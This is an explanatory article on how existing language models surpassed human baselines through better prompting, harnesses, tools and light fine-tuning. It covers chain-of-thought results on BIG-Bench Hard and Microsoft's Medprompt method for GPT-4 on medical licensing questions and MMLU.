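# Human-level results obtained from existing AI models by prompting, tools and light fine-tuning

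## What a human-baseline crossing is and what counts as elicitation

Developers and researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a test that people have also taken. When the system outscores the people, the result tends to make news, and forecasters use the dates of such results to estimate how fast the field is moving. Since 2022, many of these results have come from large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece after training on an enormous body of writing.

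Some AI models that had existed for weeks or months, and had scored below people on a test, later scored above them because someone found a better way to use the model. The change was a different prompt (the text a user gives the model), a program around the model, access to tools such as a calculator or a search engine, or a little extra training. Between 2022 and 2026 this happened with reasoning puzzles, medical exam questions, programming contests and olympiad mathematics, among other tests.

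### Baselines, ranges and crossings

A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on a test, under stated conditions, that researchers compare with an AI system's score. The number means little without the group and the conditions, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological topics, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI system's.

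The *human range* is the span of scores from untrained people to the best experts on a task. In chess, it runs from an Elo rating of about 800 for a beginner to 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A *crossing* is the first time an AI system scores above a stated human baseline. The human range contains many possible baselines, so one test can have several crossings, years apart.

Suppose a test has 200 questions on reading architectural drawings. A hundred volunteers with no training average 50%, thirty working architects average 72%, and the best of them scores 91%. AI systems take the test over the next three years.

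| Date | System | Score | Baseline that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Model A, on release | 38% | None |
| March 2024 | Model B, on release | 56% | Average volunteer |
| November 2024 | Model B, with a better prompt | 75% | Average architect |
| June 2025 | Model C, on release | 84% | No further baseline |
| February 2026 | Model C, inside a program that checks its answers | 93% | Best architect |

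A headline saying that AI now reads drawings better than humans would be defensible in March 2024, November 2024 and February 2026. The date also depends on the test conditions. Without their reference books, the architects might have averaged only 54%, and Model B would have passed them on the day of its release, eight months earlier than it did.

Real chronologies differ in the same way. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and in its best-known contest a program gets five guesses at the category of each picture. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), a study by the research project AI Impacts, tested a convenience sample of five people with no special training and no time limit. Their median error rate was 19%, and the program AlexNet passed that level in 2012 with 15.3%. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used the better of two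 annotators who had practiced on a few hundred images. That annotator made 5.1% errors, and a program passed that figure in 2015, which counts as superhuman in this chronology. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took its question from AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. It sets the beginner level at about twice that error rate and the superhuman level at half of it, so it dates the beginner crossing to 2013, the average crossing to 2015 and the superhuman crossing to 2017.

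The kind of evidence used to date a crossing can matter as much as the choice of people to compare against. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, but in the ratings that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on, the best machine overtook the best human only in 2006. Developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals, so it is hard to say when a program first beat an average player.

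### How developers make a model and how people use it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called *weights*, and they hold whatever the model has retained from its training. The first question about any method of improving a score is therefore whether it changes the weights.

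Developers first pre-train a model by passing a vast quantity of text through the network, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of good answers to users' requests. It also changes the weights, usually at far lower cost.

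Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training shifts the weights toward answers that score well. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where software can establish whether an answer is correct. Developers have used this kind of training to make *reasoning models*, which produce long chains of thought (written-out intermediate steps) unprompted. The Safety Report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such training immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, while a reasoning model considers a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer, a coffee bean.

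After training ends, a model's weights stay fixed unless the developer resumes training. A user can still change what goes into the model, how often it runs and what happens to its output.

Prompting requires the fewest resources of these changes. *Few-shot prompting* puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. *Chain-of-thought prompting* leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, so users can prompt an older model for some of the behavior that reasoning models learn in training.

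A model's output is partly random, so a user can sample several answers to the same question and submit the most common one. If fifty of seventy answers are "5" and twenty are "4", the user submits "5". To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software runs the calculation or search, and the result goes into the text that the model reads next. Neither sampling nor tool use in itself changes the model's weights.

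Longer tasks need a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures (C, U, T). The task has a state, which includes what has happened so far. At each step, C selects from that state the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model m will see, and m responds only to this selection. U then updates the state, which may involve running a tool, checking the output, or having the model summarize the history to save space. T determines whether to stop or repeat the loop. An agent is the model and harness together, and its score measures both.

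Changing the harness can move a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected published results for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, a difference of 9.5 points. The scores of six leading models, all in the standardized harness, span only 4.9 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to long tasks with many steps and to models of roughly equal ability.

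*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such gaps. A model's score changes even when it is rerun in the same harness, and earlier comparisons had not established whether switching harnesses changes it by more. In the paper's tests, the harness affected the pass rate in particular model-harness pairings, but whether it raised or lowered the rate depended on the model. A harness that lifts one model above a human baseline may therefore not help another.

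*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, but its list of components includes the choice of underlying model and the rules that send subtasks to different models. Under that definition, a "harness improvement" can include the undisclosed use of a stronger model. The narrower definition in *MedicalHarness* is safer for claims that an existing model passed a human score, because the model stays the same and any auxiliary calls go to that same model.

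*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses when it answers, not when it is trained. Long chains of thought, repeated sampling and harnesses all add to it, and can make a real result too expensive for daily use.

### Elicitation, and how much training it may include

*Elicitation* means getting better performance from a trained model by changing how it is used, without substantial new training. The term is common in safety testing, where the danger is underestimating a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses the term for everything from carefully written prompts to external tool access.

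In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed what they call post-training enhancements and divided them into five types, which are still useful for sorting the methods. For each technique, they estimated how much computation it takes and how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. The table gives one of their examples for each type.

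| Type | Example | One-time training cost, as a share of the original training | Compute per answer, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model with fine-tuning in the use of a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A prompt with solved examples that show the intermediate steps | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that has a model write code, test it, reflect on the failures and try another branch | None | About 80 times |
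| Solution choice | A "verifier" model that rates 100 solutions to a math problem, of which the program submits the best | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data generation | A model that writes its own coding puzzles and solutions, followed by fine-tuning on the solutions that run correctly | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

The types overlap, as Davidson and colleagues note, because a scaffolding program usually produces several candidate solutions and picks among them. Their figures are estimates from other people's published results and leave out human labor, which can be the larger expense. One verifier in their survey took about 0.001% of the original training compute, but its training data contained 800,000 human judgments on single steps of reasoning. Even at five seconds each, those judgments would take more than a thousand hours.

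Prompting and scaffolding need no training. Tools and data generation often do, and so does choosing among solutions when someone trains a verifier. The kind of training affects whether a result counts as coming from an "existing" model. The verifier in the table began as a copy of the model that answers the questions, and only the copy received extra training, so the answering model's weights did not change. Toolformer's own weights did change, but tool use does not require fine-tuning. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that broke a goal into subtasks and worked through them, gave GPT-4 access to the internet without fine-tuning it. At the far end, Google's researchers fine-tuned PaLM on cleaned scientific papers and used about 10% as much compute as the original training, which few people would call a change in how a model is used.

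"No new training" is therefore a matter of degree, so the definition of elicitation has to rely on the word "substantial". *Light fine-tuning*, which is extra training on a small dataset at a tiny fraction of the original cost, is a borderline case. Researchers disagree about whether it draws out an existing ability or adds a new one, and the answer depends on more than its cost.

### What late crossings leave open

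When an existing model passes a human baseline, someone has to choose a date for the crossing. In the invented test, the crossing of the architects' baseline could be dated to November 2024, when someone found the better prompt, or to March 2024, when Model B was released with everything in its weights that the prompt later used. Using the model's release date is called *backdating*. It produces a record of what models could have done, which may differ from the record of what anyone saw them do.

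The 19-point gap between Model B's two scores raises the question of how much *capability overhang* there is, meaning ability that a released model already has but no one has yet drawn out. The cases can show how large the overhang has been on particular tests, and whether it shrinks once developers build the best-known methods into training. It is harder to establish how much remains in the models now in use, because the evidence comes only when somebody finds a method that draws it out.

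People also measure progress in AI by how long programs take to get from one human level to another. They took about 49 years to get from beginner level in chess to above the best human, and about three years to get from untrained to trained human performance on ImageNet. But in the invented test, a prompt set one end of the interval between the average architect and the best one, and a new program around Model C set the other. If real intervals are like that, their length depends partly on how hard people worked at using the models they already had.

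## Chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard, 2022

The earliest case required only a longer prompt. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, October 2022) tested existing models on 23 tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B scored above the average rater on 10 of the tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, did so on 17.

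The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 text tasks that researchers at Google, OpenAI and many other places built together. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already outscored the average rater on 65% of them. Suzgun's team wanted the remaining tasks, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the team's filters. The team dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that software could not mark as multiple choice or an exact match. It then dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average rater.

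The 23 remaining tasks became BIG-Bench Hard. They include sorting words, detecting sarcasm, working out dates, and keeping track of objects that people swap with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 6,511 questions, with at most 250 per task.

The last filter removed only tasks on which the models and prompts already tried had passed the human baseline, so a newer model could pass it on some of the remaining 23 tasks with the old kind of prompt.

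### The two prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022, nine months before the BIG-Bench Hard results. They added written reasoning steps to the solved examples in a prompt. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." This raised the score of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same problems. Eight solved examples without steps had raised it only to 15.6%, so most of the benefit came from the steps rather than the examples.

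Suzgun's team wrote three examples with reasoning for each BIG-Bench Hard task. The table compares such a prompt with an answer-only one, using a slightly reworded version of an example that Wei and colleagues had written for the date task.

| | Answer-only prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | A concert planned for June 1, 1943 slipped by one day, to today. What was the date 10 days ago? | The same |
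| Example answer | May 23, 1943 | The day after June 1 is June 2, so today is June 2, 1943. Ten days earlier was May 23. The answer is May 23, 1943. |
| Question for the model | Another date problem | The same |
| Typical output | A date | A few sentences of working, then a date |

### How many tasks passed the average rater

Hecate He (2022) reported on the AI news site Synced that, with reasoning in the prompt, PaLM reached human-level results on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, and that all three models made double-digit gains in accuracy.

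Compared with the starting count of zero, these figures reflect both newer models and the prompt. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two effects. It tested text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model than those in the 2022 study, on all 23 tasks and compared its scores with those of the human raters. The model beat the average rater on 6 tasks when asked for the answer alone, and on those 6 plus 9 more when it wrote out its steps. The table gives the average scores and the scores on five of the tasks, in percent.

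| | Average rater | Best rater | Answer only | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 tasks | 68 | 95 | 55 | 72 |
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 64 | 92 | 41 | 71 |
| 12 language tasks | 71 | 97 | 67 | 74 |
| Deciding who tells the truth in a chain of claims | 81 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 65 | 100 | 25 | 72 |
| Date understanding | 77 | 100 | 61 | 84 |
| Formal fallacies | 91 | 100 | 56 | 56 |
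| Picking the funny edit of a name | 78 | 100 | 76 | 70 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on the algorithmic tasks, where a person would also want scratch paper. Scores rose by 30 points on those tasks and by 7 points on the language tasks, and the model did worse on a few language tasks when it wrote out its reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they replotted the 2022 data for Codex, whose lead over PaLM and InstructGPT came from the algorithmic tasks.

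Some of the model's 15 wins over the average human rater were narrow. On Dyck languages, where the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly, text-davinci-003 scored 50% with chain-of-thought prompting and the average rater scored 48%, a difference of five questions out of 250. Another win, on identifying a shape from drawing commands, may be partly due to a flaw in the test. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the answer is "triangle" whenever the commands include exactly three lines, so a model can get those questions right without working out the shape.

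### The raters

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* attributes the baseline to a team of "relevant human experts" who worked through the BIG-Bench tasks to check the problems and provide scores for comparison. It does not specify how many people took each task, how long they had, or what they were expert in. The STREAM standard calls for testers to report details like these. Li and colleagues add that the raters could not use code.

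The human raters' average scores ranged from 91% on formal fallacies and on a task about schedules to 10% on multi-step arithmetic. A typical arithmetic question is ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). A patient person with a pencil would get most of these right, but the best rater scored only 25%. These low scores probably reflect how the raters worked more than what they could do, so they are a weak baseline.

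The result looks much weaker compared with the best human rater. The best rater scored 100% on 18 of the 23 tasks, so a model could at most tie on those. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 beat the best rater only on multi-step arithmetic, by 48% to 25%, and tied on the task about who tells the truth. Across the whole suite, it scored 23 points below the best raters.

Li and colleagues then raised the same model's score on the suite from 72% to 84% with a method called Chain of Code. The model writes its reasoning as a program, ordinary software runs every line it can, and the model supplies the results of lines that software cannot run, such as a check for sarcasm. On the algorithmic tasks it scored 95%, above the best raters' 92%, but if multi-step arithmetic is excluded, the best raters lead by about 99% to 94%.

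In the sports understanding task, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Whether its result counts as human-level depends on the person it is compared with. The average BIG-Bench rater scored 71% and the best scored 100%. Wei and colleagues instead compared the model with an unaided sports enthusiast, who scored 84%. With their chain-of-thought prompt, PaLM 540B scored 95.4%, which beats the enthusiast and the average rater but not the best rater.

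### Why written steps help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it has to answer at once, it does no more computation on a long problem than on a short one. Writing out steps lets it do more computation on harder problems and use each finished step in later steps. In a date problem, for example, once the model has written "today is June 2, 1943", it only has to do a subtraction.

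Wei and colleagues tested several explanations on GSM8K with PaLM 540B and LaMDA 137B, another Google model:

- To give the model extra computation without any content, they had it write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. It scored about the same as with an ordinary prompt.
- In case the reasoning merely helped the model to retrieve relevant knowledge, they placed it after the answer. This also made little difference.
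- They asked for the equation alone. This helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation.

The benefit therefore comes from intermediate content before the answer, but the reasoning in the examples may not have to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the examples for BIG-Bench Hard so that the logic was nonsense but the final answers were right. One example claimed that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". Codex did almost as well with these prompts as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers.

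While preparing the experiment, they also found errors in the 2022 prompts for at least three tasks. In the arithmetic prompt, −41 changes to −61 halfway through a line, and the prompt then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the product of −41 and −3. Suzgun's team confirmed the errors.

Most likely, the examples show the model what form its output should take, and the ability to solve the problems was already in the weights. Kojima's result supports this, since "Let's think step by step" contains no information about how to solve anything. However, Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only Codex, and they altered only the reasoning in the prompt. The reasoning the model itself writes seems to matter more. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers to math problems, the reasoning was sound in 48 of them.

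### Why only large models gained

Wei and colleagues found that the prompt helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (weights) or more. It made most models below 10 billion worse, because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. Li and colleagues likewise found that written steps helped only the largest of the four OpenAI models they compared on BIG-Bench Hard.

Wei and colleagues examined 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B, a smaller version of PaLM, to see how model size affects errors. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step, and 7 to other faults such as repetition. PaLM 540B avoided many of the errors of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

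Small models also failed at simpler things. They made mistakes when copying a pattern onto new symbols, were weaker at arithmetic, and often gave no answer that the testers could mark. One wrong step can spoil the final answer, so a model that gets many steps wrong gains nothing from writing more of them. Wei and colleagues regard this analysis as preliminary and note that larger models usually receive more training computation, so the difference is hard to attribute to size alone.

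Chain of Code also helped the smaller models. Software did much of their calculation, which suggests that part of their difficulty was in carrying out steps rather than planning them.

### The suite since 2022

GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 69% on BIG-Bench Hard in Li and colleagues' tests when asked for the answer alone, and 88% with written steps. The 69% is one point above the average human rater and close to the 72% that the older text-davinci-003 reached only with written steps. On this suite, then, prompting the older model for written steps raised its score roughly as much as switching to GPT-4 without them.

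By February 2025, according to Kazemi and colleagues, the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped including the suite in their reports on new models. Models had also begun to use some of the older techniques without a special prompt. When Kazemi and colleagues lengthened the expressions in the true-or-false task to make it harder, their test model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote a line of Python to evaluate them, and its accuracy stayed high.

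Their replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, has a harder counterpart for each of the 23 tasks, with inputs about six times as long. They scored models with a harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if a model does badly on even a few tasks. The best general-purpose model got 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 44.8%. With ordinary averages, the top scores were 23.9% and 54.2%. Reasoning models gained most on counting, planning and arithmetic, and least on humor, sarcasm and common sense, a pattern similar to the gains from written steps in 2022.

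Those scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what today's best models would get, because developers have replaced the leading models several times since. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the strongest reasoning models' results as modest, but gives no figures. Small models do poorly. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model of about 7 billion parameters reached 14.29% after extra training on synthetic puzzles. Without that training, it did worse than always giving the most common answer to each task.

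Kazemi and colleagues compared the models they tested with random guessing, not with people, so the newer suite has no average-rater score for a model to beat.

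## GPT-4 with engineered prompts on medical licensing questions and MMLU, 2023

Models passed the average rater on BIG-Bench Hard with prompts containing three worked examples. In 2023, Microsoft researchers built a longer prompting procedure for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), from 81.4% to 90.2% without changing the model's weights. That December, Google and Microsoft each claimed an expert-level score on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a much broader collection of exam questions, and both claims depended on how the testers used the model.

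Doctors must pass all three steps of the USMLE to practice in the United States without supervision. MedQA imitates the exam with material from unofficial sources. The version that researchers usually report results on has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing would earn about 25%. One question describes a 65-year-old man with stiff limbs, a shuffling walk and a tremor, who improves after taking an antiviral drug, and asks which drug it was. The symptoms point to Parkinson's disease. The options include levodopa, a common treatment for Parkinson's, but it is not an antiviral. The answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also eases Parkinson's symptoms.

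### Google's medical models and plain GPT-4

Google's researchers took an early lead on MedQA with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM 540B fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that it scored 60.3% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and the same when the examples included reasoning that the team wrote with clinicians. When the team sampled 11 chains of thought per question and took the most common answer, the score rose to 67.6%.

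The team adapted Flan-PaLM into a medical model, Med-PaLM, to give better long answers to patients' questions. They froze the weights and trained only a short sequence of numbers placed before every prompt, using 40 example answers from a panel of five clinicians. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA with voting, no higher than Flan-PaLM with voting. The gain over 60.3% therefore came from voting, not from medical training.

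OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, Nori, King and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested it with deliberately simple prompts in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Each prompt had a one-line introduction, the question and its options, and GPT-4 had to reply with a single letter. It scored 78.9% with no solved examples and 81.4% with five randomly chosen ones.

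The team also briefly tried two ways to improve the scores. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not raise its score on an official sample exam. Replacing the random examples with ones clinicians had picked raised the MedQA score by about one point but slightly lowered the scores on three other question sets. Even so, the team wrote that careful work on prompting and fine-tuning would very likely bring significantly higher scores.

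Google had announced Med-PaLM 2 on March 14, a few days before those results came out. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning Google's newer model, PaLM 2, on medical data, including MedQA's 10,178 training questions. They also used their own prompting method, ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 reasoned answers to a question. It then reads the question and all 11 answers and writes an improved answer, and it does this second step 33 times. The most common of the 33 answers is the final answer.

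The table gives the main MedQA scores, with the number of times each method runs the model for one question.

| Results published | Model | Method | Runs per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | A few solved examples | 1 | 60.3% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Vote over chains of thought | 11 | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Five random solved examples | 1 | 81.4% |
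| April 2023 | GPT-4-base | Five random solved examples | 1 | 86.1% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Five solved examples | 1 | 79.7% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Ensemble refinement | 44 | 85.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned only on MedQA | Best method tried | Up to 44 | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Medprompt | 5 | 90.2% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Medprompt, larger settings | 11 | 90.6% |

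Med-PaLM 2's lead over plain GPT-4 depended on special prompting. When both models got five solved examples and answered directly, GPT-4 was ahead by 1.7 points. Until November, comparisons used an elaborate prompting method for the specialist model but not for the general one. Medprompt gave GPT-4 an elaborate method too, so its win over Med-PaLM 2 is not a direct comparison of prompting with fine-tuning.

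GPT-4-base is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe output. With plain prompts, it came within about five questions of Med-PaLM 2's best score. The released model scored 4.7 points lower than GPT-4-base on MedQA, and Nori, King and colleagues concluded that the later training could lower scores on medical tests. At least part of the performance that Medprompt got from GPT-4 had therefore appeared months earlier, in a version the public could not use.

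### How Medprompt works

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) introduced Medprompt, which has a preparation stage that runs once and an answering stage that runs for every test question.

The preparation uses training questions that come with an answer key. For each one, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. If the answer matches the key, the program stores the question with GPT-4's reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the question. Nori, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot catch bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right answer. Codex's results with nonsensical prompts on BIG-Bench Hard suggest that some such examples may do little harm.

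The program also needs a way to find stored questions that resemble a new one. It passes every question through an embedding model, a small model that turns a text into a *vector*, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If v and w are the vectors of two questions, the distance between them is

distance = 1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries and |v| is the length of v. Real vectors have many entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is zero and the distance is 1. For each test question, the program takes the five stored questions at the smallest distance.

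The prompt contains those five questions with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, followed by the new question. A question about a tremor might come with examples about other neurological conditions, whereas a fixed prompt would show the same five examples every time. GPT-4 then writes its reasoning and an answer.

The program repeats this five times and puts the answer options in a new order each time. Language models can favor an option because of its position in the list, and GPT-4 did so mildly. The letters in front of the drugs in the Parkinson's question change from run to run, so the program counts votes by drug. If GPT-4 picks amantadine in three runs and levodopa in the other two, the program submits amantadine. An answer that GPT-4 picked only because it was listed first would tend to lose votes when it moved.

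### What each step added

Microsoft's blog post *The Power of Prompting*, which accompanied the paper, includes a chart of MedQA scores as the researchers added one technique after another.

| Prompt | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 81.7% | |
| Random solved examples | 83.9% | 2.2 points |
| The same, with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3% | 3.4 points |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 points |
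| Five runs with shuffled options and a vote | 90.2% | 1.8 points |

These gains are approximate. The paper's text gives 2.2 points for the last step, and the chart's starting score is almost three points above the 78.9% that Nori, King and colleagues had measured without examples. The gains also depend on the order in which the techniques were added, because the techniques interact and later ones have fewer errors left to fix. Averaging each technique's gain over every possible order would divide the credit more fairly, but it would take many more runs.

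Written reasoning added the most to GPT-4's score, although it had not helped Flan-PaLM, or GPT-4 itself in March. In the March test, GPT-4 was told to think step by step but had no examples to follow. Flan-PaLM had examples, but people had written the reasoning in them. Nori, Lee and colleagues compared human-written reasoning with GPT-4's own, using the same number of fixed examples and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning that clinicians had written for Google's models and 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself.

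One example asks which muscle would help with a rib problem. The clinicians' two-sentence version tells the model to go step by step and names the one muscle among the options that starts at the right ribs. In its own version, GPT-4 first identifies the muscle mainly responsible, finds that it is not among the options, and then works out which of the others could move the ribs. Nori, Lee and colleagues suggest that the longer reasoning may suit the model better, or that the clinicians' examples may contain assumptions that do not fit every question, but they did not test either explanation.

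With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, so it got 9.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2's best version. That is about 125 wrong answers out of 1,273 instead of 172, or 27% fewer, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Passing 90% matters less, since GPT-4 did so by only two or three questions. The follow-up paper *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 later scored higher still without Medprompt.

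The method also needed fewer runs per question than Google's, five instead of 44, but those counts leave out the preparation. If the researchers used all 10,178 training questions, GPT-4 had to write at least that many explanations in advance, more than the 6,365 runs the whole test needed. The preparation only has to be done once, even if the method is used repeatedly.

Medprompt needs thousands of questions with known answers, preferably similar to those in the test, but it does not need clinicians to write examples. Google used the same kind of data to adjust Med-PaLM 2's weights. Medprompt instead put five of the solved questions into each prompt and left the model's weights unchanged, so it still counts as elicitation. A user without such questions could not expect the full gain, though the chart suggests that most of it does not depend on finding similar examples.

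### The control against overfitting

Researchers who try many prompts on the same questions may end up with one that happens to suit those questions and does worse on new ones. This is called overfitting, and it can happen even when the model's weights don't change. To check for it, Nori, Lee and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of each question set before they began and looked at it only after settling on a method. Across nine medical question sets, GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the set-aside questions. The set-aside score was higher in six of the nine.

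Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, and they then ran it unchanged on eight question sets from other areas, including law, accounting, philosophy, electrical engineering and nursing. It raised GPT-4's score by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt without examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets.

Nori, Lee and colleagues also reported the best results to date on all nine medical sets, though the margins varied. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt tied with Med-PaLM 2 at 95.2%. On PubMedQA, where the model reads the summary of a research paper and answers yes, no or maybe, GPT-4 scored 82.0% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 81.8%, a difference of one question in 500. The comparison favors Google's model, because its scores are the best of several methods for each set, while the Microsoft team used one method throughout.

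### The pass mark and stronger human scores

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 20 percentage points above the licensing exam's pass mark with plain prompts, without Medprompt. The pass mark is about 60% of the multiple-choice questions. Nori, King and colleagues also bought official practice material from the board that runs the exam. GPT-4 averaged 86.7% on both official sets with five random examples in the prompt, and about 84% with none.

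Whether older models reached the same pass mark depended on how they were prompted and sampled. InstructGPT scored 46.0% on MedQA when it answered directly. Codex scored 60.2%, almost exactly the pass mark, when researchers sampled 100 chains of thought for every question and took a vote. Flan-PaLM was also at the mark with a plain prompt and cleared it comfortably only after voting. GPT-4 then scored far higher in a single run, without writing out any reasoning.

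In November, Medprompt enabled a general model to outperform a specialist one. This result compares two AI systems and does not show that the model crossed a human baseline. A pass mark is also a low baseline, since it represents the weakest candidate the examiners would accept.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) gives a better human baseline, putting the 95th percentile of test-takers on the US licensing exams at around 87%. If that figure held for MedQA, plain GPT-4 (81.4%) and Med-PaLM 2 (86.5%) would both fall short of it, and GPT-4 would pass it only with Medprompt. But the comparison is loose, because MedQA is not the official exam and its four-option version is easier than the five-option one, on which plain GPT-4 scored 78.6%. The paper gave the 87% for the exams behind MMLU's professional medicine questions, and GPT-4 scored 93.8% on those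 questions in March with plain prompts. So whether GPT-4 needed engineered prompts to beat a top medical student depends on whether one uses MedQA or MMLU.

The human baseline on PubMedQA comes from a single rater, who agreed with the official answers 78.0% of the time. GPT-4 scored about 75% with plain prompts and passed that baseline with Medprompt, scoring 82.0%. Flan-PaLM had already passed it in 2022 with 79.0%.

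### Two claims to expert level on MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. Guessing would score 25%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. In the 2020 paper that introduced the test, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

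Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert accuracy on MMLU without testing a group of experts, and described it as approximate. For real exams whose questions went into MMLU, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, such as 87% for medical licensing. Where they could not find such a figure, they made what they called an educated guess. The total represents near-top performance in every subject, which no single person could be expected to achieve across all 57.

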